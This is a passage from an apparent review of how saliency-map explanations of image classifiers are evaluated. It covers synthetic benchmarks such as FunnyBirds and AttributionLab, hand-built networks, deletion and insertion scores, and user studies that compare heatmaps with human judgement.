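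The counterexample answers that last point well. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure different things, so a low correlation between them isn't a defect in either. But the counterexample proves only that reversals can happen, not that they explain most of the disagreement in practice. It also can't explain why LRP and plain gradients swapped ranks on MNIST when blurring replaced noise. Users have no obvious reason to care more about the effect of noise than that of blurring, so that reversal looks more like measurement error. The paper leaves open whether the choice of fill is part of the claim or part of the measurement. Comparing a credit applicant with someone who just qualified has a clear meaning, but few fills for a photograph have one.

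If researchers stated what an explanation is meant to show before running any test, it would help them separate the two kinds of disagreement. It would also keep them from choosing an interpretation afterwards to fit the best score.

### Birds with removable parts

Testing validity requires a case where the right answer is known. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, who also devised the test that deletes one patch at a time, built the artificial dataset *FunnyBirds* for this purpose. It contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, attached to a neutral body. Because a computer renders every picture, it can draw the same bird again without its beak. The background then shows where the beak was, so no blank area has to be filled in.

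The networks also train on birds with missing parts. If three species share all the parts that remain, each counts as correct with a probability of one third. An incomplete bird therefore resembles the network's training images, unlike a photograph with a grey rectangle in it.

To score a heatmap, Hesse and colleagues add up its values within each part and count a part as highlighted if it holds more than a certain share of the total. Their completeness score combines four checks:

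- *Coverage*, $C$, is the share of a sufficient set of parts that the map highlights. A set is sufficient if no other species has the same combination. If several sets qualify, the check uses the one that overlaps most with the map.
- *Preservation*, $P$, is how often the prediction stays the same when only the highlighted parts remain.
- *Deletion*, $X$, is how often the prediction changes when the highlighted parts disappear.
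- *Distractibility*, $D$, is the share of irrelevant parts and background objects that the map leaves unhighlighted. An item is irrelevant if removing it lowers the logit by less than 5 per cent.

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{C + P + X}{3} + D \right)$$

Suppose a network recognises a species by its beak and tail together, and a map highlights the beak, the tail and the feet. The map scores 1 on each of the first three checks. If the feet and three background objects are irrelevant, the map has highlighted one of the four irrelevant items, so $D$ is 0.75 and completeness is 0.875. A map that highlights everything scores 1 on the first three checks and 0 on the last, for a total of 0.5. A blank map should also score about 0.5, because it fails the first three checks and passes the last, so a map can score near 0.5 without showing which features the network uses.

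Coverage checks the map against the design of the dataset, but the network may have learned something else. If the wings and feet also identify the species, a map that highlights them gets the maximum coverage score even though this network uses the beak and tail. Preservation and deletion should detect the mistake because they run the network.

A separate correctness score compares each part's value in the map with how much the logit falls when only that part is removed. Hesse and colleagues call these drops "ground truth", but acknowledge that this relies on a simplified model in which each part acts separately. Duplicated evidence would therefore seem unimportant, as in the photograph of two dogs.

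The evaluation covered 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Among the general-purpose methods, Integrated Gradients did best on average. LIME identified the important parts about as completely, but was poor at showing how important each one was. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to be less complete, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. RISE had the best results in every column of the original comparison of deletion and insertion scores, so doing well on those scores doesn't guarantee doing well in this evaluation. Every method was weak on correctness, which suggests that heatmaps are better at showing where the evidence is than how much each piece matters.

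Researchers still use the benchmark. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) evaluated their explanation method both on the benchmark and with tests that perturb the image. ConEx builds its maps from named features such as "yellow beak", so a benchmark based on parts such as beaks and tails probably suits it.

### Networks built by hand

Designing the images doesn't control what a network learns from them. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a dataset that had relevant objects both in the centre and near the edge. A network reached 100 per cent accuracy without using the central objects. A faithful map would leave those objects out, and a benchmark that counted them as part of the correct answer would give the map a lower score.

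Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of a network themselves. Its task is to decide which of several colours covers the most pixels. One part of the network detects a colour with red, green and blue values $(R, G, B)$ by computing:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2 \right)$$

Each $I$ is 1 if the pixel has exactly the right value and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The result is 1 if all three values match and 0 if only two match. Later layers count the matching pixels, so every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally, either for or against the chosen colour, and the background doesn't matter.

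An optional "unseen data effect" adds channels that respond to any colour outside the design and feed into the count through random connections. This makes the output unpredictable, imitating a trained network that meets an unfamiliar fill. The table shows how well three metrics ranked explanation methods, measured by rank correlation with the true ranking. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the fall in score follows the sum of those pixels' values in the map.

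| Metric | Unseen data effect off | Unseen data effect on |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the effect on, the insertion ranking was no better than chance. This fits the finding in *Back to the Baseline* that most of an insertion score comes from unusual images. But insertion's correlation was only 0.42 even with the effect off, so unusual images can't be the whole problem. The study ranked few methods, so each correlation is imprecise, but all three metrics got worse with the effect on.

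Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanation methods directly, with a pass mark of 0.5 on the F1 score. This score balances how much of a map's total value falls on relevant pixels against how much of the relevant area the map covers. LIME's result depended on how it divided the image. It failed with the Felzenszwalb algorithm, passed with Quickshift, and passed a stricter mark of 0.6 only with Segment Anything. Segment Anything can easily outline patches of solid colour, so its advantage may be smaller in photographs where the evidence is a texture or part of an object.

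Integrated Gradients failed with a black reference image (0, 0, 0) and passed with one in the true background colour (20, 20, 20), a difference few people could see. DeepSHAP located the relevant pixels well enough to pass, but often didn't distinguish those that counted for the answer from those that counted against it.

### When the right answer is a convention

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, also built a network by hand, which recognises small patterns and combines them with the logical rules "and", "or" and "not". They trace each pixel's influence back through these rules to compute a correct map, with positive and negative values.

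Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, both had a precision of 0.70 on pixels that counted in favour of the answer, but only 0.44 and 0.47 on pixels that counted against it. Brandt and colleagues also report a "completeness" score, but it measures the error in a map's values on the pixels that actually contributed and does not involve a retention test.

Even with every weight known, they had to decide how to divide the credit. When two patterns are both needed, as with the wheels of the bicycle, each gets full credit. When either would do, as with the two dogs, they share it. Other reasonable rules give different answers:

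| Rule | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt and colleagues | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Effect of deleting one at a time | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

An explanation method that follows a different rule from the benchmark will score lower even if it is not wrong about the network. As with the four-part counterexample, we can judge a map right or wrong only after defining exactly what it represents.

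### How far the results carry over

Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that fails on a simple, fully known, hand-built network is hard to trust on a complicated one, while passing proves nothing about other networks. But failures need careful interpretation. Integrated Gradients failed with one shade of black and passed with another, so the failure came from that setting. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM passed only after the experimenters blurred the correct answer to match.

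Success on a test can also be misleading. Guided backpropagation did reasonably well on the network that Brandt and colleagues built, but worse than a random choice of pixels when Hooker and colleagues retrained networks on photographs. The two tests measure different things, and retraining has its own biases. Still, a method that mostly reproduces the prominent patterns in an image could do well when those patterns are the evidence.

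The correct answers for the hand-built networks are exact, but these networks don't behave quite like trained ones, and neither study covers transformers. Although the bird networks learned from examples in the normal way, their correct answers are only estimates. Hesse and colleagues found that more realistic backgrounds and textures barely changed their results, but they still recommend testing on natural photographs as well.

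In the benchmarks' own results, the order of the explanation methods changed from one network to another, even though all the networks were trained on the same bird images. RISE and gradient times input, for instance, swapped places. There is therefore little reason to expect a ranking to hold for a different network applied to chest X-rays. The benchmarks are more useful for finding specific faults, such as LIME's dependence on its segments, which a developer can then look for in the model that needs explaining.

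## How the scores relate to human judgements

People are the intended users of heatmaps, so researchers also compare explanations, and the scores that explanations get, with human judgements. They ask people to do four different things: mark the region of an image that matters, rate an explanation, classify an image from the highlighted region alone, or predict what the model will do. The classifier that mistook huskies in snow for wolves shows how differently these tasks can turn out:

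| Task | Map of the dog (unfaithful) | Map of the snow (faithful) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the map with the region people mark | Good match | Poor match |
| Rate the explanation | Probably high | Probably low |
| Recognise the animal from the region alone | Easy | Impossible |
| Predict the classifier's answers to new photographs | Misleading | Helpful |

The first three tasks favour the unfaithful map because people can do them without knowing anything about the classifier. If the classifier had relied on the dog, all four tasks and a faithfulness score would favour the map of the dog. Whether human judgements agree with faithfulness scores therefore depends partly on whether the model uses the same evidence as people.

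### Marking the relevant region

An explanation map is usually compared with human judgement by checking it against a box that someone has drawn around the object. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, describe three such scores. In the Pointing Game, a map scores a hit if its highest value falls inside the box. Intersection over union measures how closely the highlighted region and the box overlap. Weakly supervised localisation puts a box around the highlighted region and counts the map as correct if the two boxes have an intersection over union above 0.5. All three scores assume that a good map overlaps the human box, and none involves running the model on an altered image.

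Petsiuk and colleagues' objection that a network may rely on something outside the object also applies to other comparisons with human knowledge. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) raises it against a comparison between a cancer model's attributions and scientific knowledge about cancer, and against an experiment with pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. The experimenters concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background, because a network could classify the pictures accurately from the background alone. But the network might still have used the animal when both were visible.

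The same problem arises with text. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", one explanation method marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, and its inventors counted this as a success because people read the phrase that way. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists this kind of evidence among flawed evaluations. Zhang and colleagues, who built a network by hand to test explanations, call the mistake confirmation bias, because people accept a map that highlights what they would have used themselves. Zhang and colleagues still consider human inspection useful for debugging.

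In medical imaging, a paper may report that its heatmaps overlap better with the lesions that radiologists have outlined. The improvement may come from a change in the explanation method or in the classifier. Suppose a classifier detects tumours partly from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of the image. A new explanation method that fits the outlines more closely but ignores the corner is less faithful. Retraining the classifier to use the lesion could improve both overlap and faithfulness. To confirm that the classifier now relies on the lesion, researchers would still have to delete the lesion from the image and measure how the classifier's score changes.

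The regions people mark as relevant may not be the ones they use to recognise an image. *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants ranked 50 segments of a scene by their relevance to its class. They put the main object first and neglected its surroundings. A second group tried to recognise the scenes as the segments appeared one by one, and needed fewer segments when the order came from a neural network than when it came from the first group.

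### Testing human attention as an explanation

In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treated human attention as if it were an explanation. They recorded where people looked in an image, turned the recordings into maps, and ran deletion and insertion tests on the maps.

One study tested image classification with 144 ImageNet photographs and two networks, ResNet-50 and Xception. It made human attention maps from the eye movements of people doing one of two tasks. Some named the object as quickly as possible, and others explained in writing why the image belonged to its class, as if to a young child. The maps from both tasks scored worse than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The maps from the explanation task scored better than those from the naming task, perhaps because people look at more of the evidence when they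 have to give an explanation.

For object detection, 49 people searched one set of 160 driving scenes for vehicles, and 27 people searched another set. The human maps beat the existing explanation methods on most insertion tests, although the participants knew nothing about the two detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN. The human maps also did better on deletion for YOLOv5s, but not for Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues discount the Faster R-CNN deletion result because the explanation methods produced fragmented maps for that detector, which can distort the score.

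Liu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors may rely on similar features in this task. This is plausible because a detector has to locate the vehicle, so most of its evidence should be on or near the vehicle. But the human maps also had an advantage because Liu and colleagues blurred them after combining all participants' eye movements. Vandersmissen and Oramas found that blurring alone can raise an insertion score.

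Across individual images, a map's similarity to human attention correlated only weakly, if at all, with its faithfulness scores. For maps from two gradient methods, the correlation with the insertion score was 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN. The correlations with the deletion score were −0.03 and −0.04, and neither was statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues then trained an explanation method to imitate human attention by adjusting only eight parameters, which control how it weights and smooths the network's internal signals. For classification, the training made the maps more like human attention but slightly lowered most of their faithfulness scores. For detection, it improved both the similarity to human attention and the faithfulness scores, except the deletion score for Faster R-CNN. With the settings learned from driving scenes, the method also outperformed Grad-CAM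 on 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes, scoring 0.133 against 0.109 on insertion and 0.756 against 0.741 on deletion (higher is better for both in this study). Making maps more human-like can therefore raise or lower their faithfulness scores, depending on the task.

### Rating explanations

The largest set of ratings comes from Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. They hired 24 annotators in India, aged 19 to 37, and trained them in the basics of explanation methods. The annotators rated explanations of 1,000 images on a five-point scale. Five people rated each explanation on six questions, which produced 633,000 ratings. The questions included whether the explanation matched how the annotator would explain the predicted class and whether it was easy to understand.

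Kazmierczak and colleagues compared the ratings of heatmaps with a faithfulness score that combines a deletion test and a retention test. They computed this score with four different fills. The Pearson correlation in the table measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only their rankings:

| Fill | Matches own explanation, Pearson | Matches own explanation, Spearman | Easy to understand, Pearson | Easy to understand, Spearman |
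|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAD's interpolation | 0.029 | −0.047 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| Black patches | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.079 | 0.065 |
| Uniform noise | 0.037 | −0.036 | 0.029 | 0.005 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.036 | −0.032 | 0.027 | 0.004 |

The highest correlation is 0.111, which means that faithfulness accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The correlation is highly statistically significant only because there are so many ratings.

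Random disagreement between annotators doesn't explain the low figures. When annotators rated how well a heatmap matched their own explanation, their individual ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the most common answer. That figure is somewhat inflated, because each annotator's own vote helped determine the most common answer, but the annotators clearly agreed to some extent. Their agreement seems to have come partly from a preference for stable heatmaps. Heatmaps that changed more when the experimenters added noise to the image got lower ratings, with a rank correlation that reached −0.33, several times stronger than any correlation with faithfulness.

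The comparison pools different images, which is also a weakness of Vandersmissen and Oramas's comparison of insertion and deletion scores. It would be fairer to check whether people prefer the most faithful of several explanations of the same prediction.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a program to predict the ratings and used it to choose the most appealing of several explanations for each image. The chosen explanations had an average faithfulness of 0.0627, compared with 0.0579 for all the explanations. The researchers present this as a good result because choosing appealing explanations did not make them less faithful, but the small difference also means that appeal barely predicted faithfulness.

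They then altered RISE, which builds its map from random masks, so that each mask's weight depended on the predicted human rating instead of the classifier's score. The resulting maps left out some relevant areas and highlighted other areas for no apparent reason. People might like such maps, but the maps contain almost no information about the classifier.

#### Ratings of completeness

"Completeness" in a user study may be an opinion rather than the result of a retention test. Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors*, asked 14 AI researchers to judge explanations of a model's answers to questions about 40 images. Half of the explanations that each researcher saw used a grid of superpixels, and the other half used regions derived from features inside the model. For completeness, the researchers rated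 their agreement with the statement that the highlighted areas covered all the regions relevant to the caption, meaning the model's answer. A rating of 1 meant total agreement and 5 meant total disagreement, so lower is better:

| Regions | Completeness | Detail | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | 2.48 | 2.46 | 2.51 |
| Feature-based | 2.50 | 2.18 | 2.32 |

The two kinds of region scored equally well on completeness, but the feature-based ones scored better on detail and satisfaction. The researchers agreed only weakly in their ratings (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23), and they could not tell which regions the model had used. The ratings measure whether a region contains everything a person thinks is relevant, so an explanation with a small sufficiency gap could easily get a poor rating.

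People may not be able to tell by looking at a map whether it depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some existing methods produced maps that depended neither on the model nor on the relationship between the training images and their labels. They compare such methods to edge detectors. Outlines of objects look sensible to people, so a high rating is weak evidence that a map depends on the model.

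### Classifying from the highlighted region alone

People can also take a retention test. The experimenter shows people and the model the same highlighted regions and checks which explanation method helps each most.

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) tested people on photographs of happy and angry faces. They ranked the pixels using plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and guided backpropagation, and showed between 5 and 60 per cent of each image to 62 participants recruited online. The participants could answer "happy", "angry" or "I don't know".

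People recognised expressions best with guided backpropagation, followed by LRP and then plain gradients. The differences were largest when about 15 per cent of the pixels were visible, and disappeared above 45 per cent, where everyone could recognise the expression. The model's results gave no clear ranking, and plain gradients sometimes came first. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that tests without people don't reflect how useful an explanation is to people.

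The lack of a clear ranking for the model may partly reflect the small sample of only ten source photographs. The human ranking is also a poor guide to faithfulness. Guided backpropagation tends to pick out prominent lines, which are what a person needs to recognise a smile, but it did poorly in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

#### Segments chosen by people and by explanation methods

*Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* makes a more detailed comparison, using 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) or landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). The experimenters kept only 5 per cent of each photograph visible and blacked out the rest. They chose the visible segments using four sources: eye movements, outlines that people drew around the most relevant area, Grad-CAM, and XRAI, which adds up pixel attributions within regions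 of the image. They applied Grad-CAM and XRAI to the same network, a ResNet-152.

In the first experiment, 24 people saw a word such as "desert", followed by a segment, and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. They could often answer by elimination, because a dark square might be hard to identify but is clearly not a desert. The second experiment therefore used 24 new people and harder mismatches, such as "wheat field" followed by part of a desert. The network then classified the same segments. Its top-5 accuracy is how often the right class was among its five best guesses:

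| Source of segment | People's errors: objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes | Network's top-5 accuracy: objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% | 0% | 5% |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% | 0% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The results for people and the network partly agreed. Both did better with XRAI on objects and with Grad-CAM on landscapes. However, each of the network's figures comes from only 20 images, so the 15 per cent for landscapes represents three images. The difference between the two methods in people's errors on landscapes was significant only in the first experiment.

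The segments that people had chosen gave different results for people and for the network. For objects, segments based on eye movements and on drawn outlines were equally useful to people, but the network's accuracy was 35 per cent with eye movements and 80 per cent with outlines. The experimenters suspect that the eye-movement segments lowered accuracy because they were scattered blobs with sharp edges. People can ignore those edges, but a network may react to them, as it does to speckle in a deletion test.

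The drawn outlines also had higher completeness on objects than both explanation methods, even though those methods were explaining this network. A person who knows nothing about a network can therefore choose a region with higher completeness than the network's attribution map. This shows only that an object's most recognisable part is good evidence for both the person and the network, not that the person understands the network.

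In the third experiment, 32 of the participants rated how well each segment depicted its category, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ratings largely followed the earlier results, so in this study people's opinions were a fair guide to what they could recognise. For objects, drawn outlines averaged 9.7, XRAI 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7.

The results for indoor scenes depended heavily on segment size. The network recognised none of the scenes from 5 per cent of the image. With larger segments, those chosen by XRAI gave the best results, with a top-5 accuracy of about 90 per cent once more than 30 per cent of the image was visible. At 5 per cent, people had the most trouble with XRAI's segments. Nobody tested people on the larger segments, so it is unclear whether their ranking would also have changed.

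#### When people see nothing in the evidence

A classifier can also be confident about pixels that look meaningless to people, which researchers call overinterpretation. These pixels have high completeness, but people would not recognise the object from them. Kelly and Chockler's small sufficient sets show how little of an image some classifiers need, and Gupta and colleagues' frog masks are a more extreme case.

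Overinterpretation is a fault in the classifier, and a map that reveals it may be entirely faithful. Replacing the map with one that people recognise more easily would hide the fault. But a high score on meaningless pixels may also be an artefact of the search or the fill, and people can't tell an artefact from a classifier fault by whether they recognise the pixels.

Conversely, a region can be meaningful to people without being enough for the model. With Grad-CAM's segments of indoor scenes, people had an error rate of only 6 per cent, while the network never had the right class in its top five. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had to choose between "match" and "mismatch" while the network had 365 classes to choose from.

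### Predicting and checking the model

Predicting a model's behaviour is the human task closest to faithfulness, because the right answer depends on what the model does. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps helped people learn about some of the features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

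In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at images with their saliency maps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so the maps could mislead people without their noticing.

There is some evidence that faithful saliency maps help people understand a model and that unfaithful ones can hinder them. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, describes a 2022 experiment by Colin and colleagues that included maps unrelated to the model. People who saw these maps predicted the model's behaviour worse than people who saw no maps, while the real maps were more helpful. According to *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the real maps helped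 people detect biases and work out the model's strategy, but not understand its failures.

#### Deciding whether the model is right

Nguyen and colleagues gave people a different task. In their main study, 320 people with no special expertise saw a photograph, a label from the network ResNet-34 and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw one kind of explanation. Besides Grad-CAM, there was Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that give the highest class score on their own. A third group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a picture and takes no account of the classifier. A fourth saw the three most similar training images with the same label. These are the average accuracies, on a deliberately difficult mix that included images altered to fool the network:

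| What people saw | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, none of the three kinds of heatmap was significantly better than the others. On the dog images, people who saw Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or similar training images did significantly worse than those who saw only the model's confidence. Extremal Perturbation is in effect a search for high completeness, so here a method built around completeness did not help people.

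Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs alone. The network by itself, accepting its own labels above a certain confidence, reached 80.8 per cent. People who saw its confidence reached 84.8 per cent, and those who also saw a heatmap reached about 87 to 89 per cent, even when the heatmap did not depend on the classifier. A heatmap may only need to draw attention to the object to help people decide whether a label fits a photograph, but it needs to be faithful when the question is about the classifier, as in Colin and colleagues' experiment.

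The study is often relevant to claims that automatic scores fail to predict usefulness, but it tested only the three localisation scores, not deletion or insertion. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the scores' correlations with people's accuracy were 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the Pointing Game and 0.15 for weakly supervised localisation. For Grad-CAM on the dog dataset, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Nguyen and colleagues computed the correlations only for images the network had classified correctly, so they don't show whether better-localised maps would help people catch the network's mistakes.

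In a repeat of the study with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar training images were right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.0 per cent of the time. The groups were tiny, but the result is consistent with *How explainable AI affects human performance*, which found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed saliency maps.

### Matching the metric to the question

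A map may fail to help because it explains something other than what the user wants to know. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps on the altered dog photographs often highlighted a large part of the dog's body without picking out any feature that identified the breed. Such a map could be good for explaining why the model recognised a dog but useless for explaining why it chose husky.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes matching the evaluation to the user's question. The deletion test can do this with a change of score. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 0.60 for "husky", 0.30 for "malamute" and almost nothing for other dogs. Hiding the markings on the face changes these to 0.30 and 0.60:

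| Question | Score to track | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why a dog? | Sum over all dog breeds | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Why a husky? | "Husky" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Why a husky and not a malamute? | "Husky" minus "malamute" | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.60 |

The same region is irrelevant to the first question but determines the answer to the third. A standard deletion test tracks only the score for "husky", so it would penalise a map that correctly showed why the classifier detected a dog.

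All three versions still measure faithfulness, because the answer comes from the classifier and not from what people expect. However, it is difficult to find out which question users are asking. A vet and a dog breeder may have different questions about the same heatmap, and a benchmark with a single score can address only one of them. The question also depends on how the classes are grouped. If the classifier has a wolf class, including it in the first sum would change the question to "why a dog or a wolf?"

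### Whether agreement with people should count

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. Liu and colleagues' classification results support this view, since training maps to look more human mostly made the maps less faithful.

Others treat human judgement as a separate requirement. Kazmierczak and colleagues describe ratings and faithfulness scores as complementary, and *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that evaluations should include both. A faithful map that nobody can interpret is of little use to a doctor. This is a good reason to report both results, but not to average them, because a high human rating could then offset poor faithfulness to the model.

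Biessmann and Refiano go further and judge an explanation by whether it helps people make faster and more accurate decisions. This standard is reasonable for a tool meant only to help people classify images. But the heatmaps that did not depend on the classifier show that an image can help people decide without explaining anything about the model.

Faithfulness has to come first for someone auditing a model, because Colin and colleagues' participants did worse with unrelated maps than with no map. Human performance is then a sensible way to choose between similarly faithful maps. A developer could ask people to use each map to predict the model's answers to new photographs, including some in which a suspected shortcut, such as snow, points to the wrong answer.
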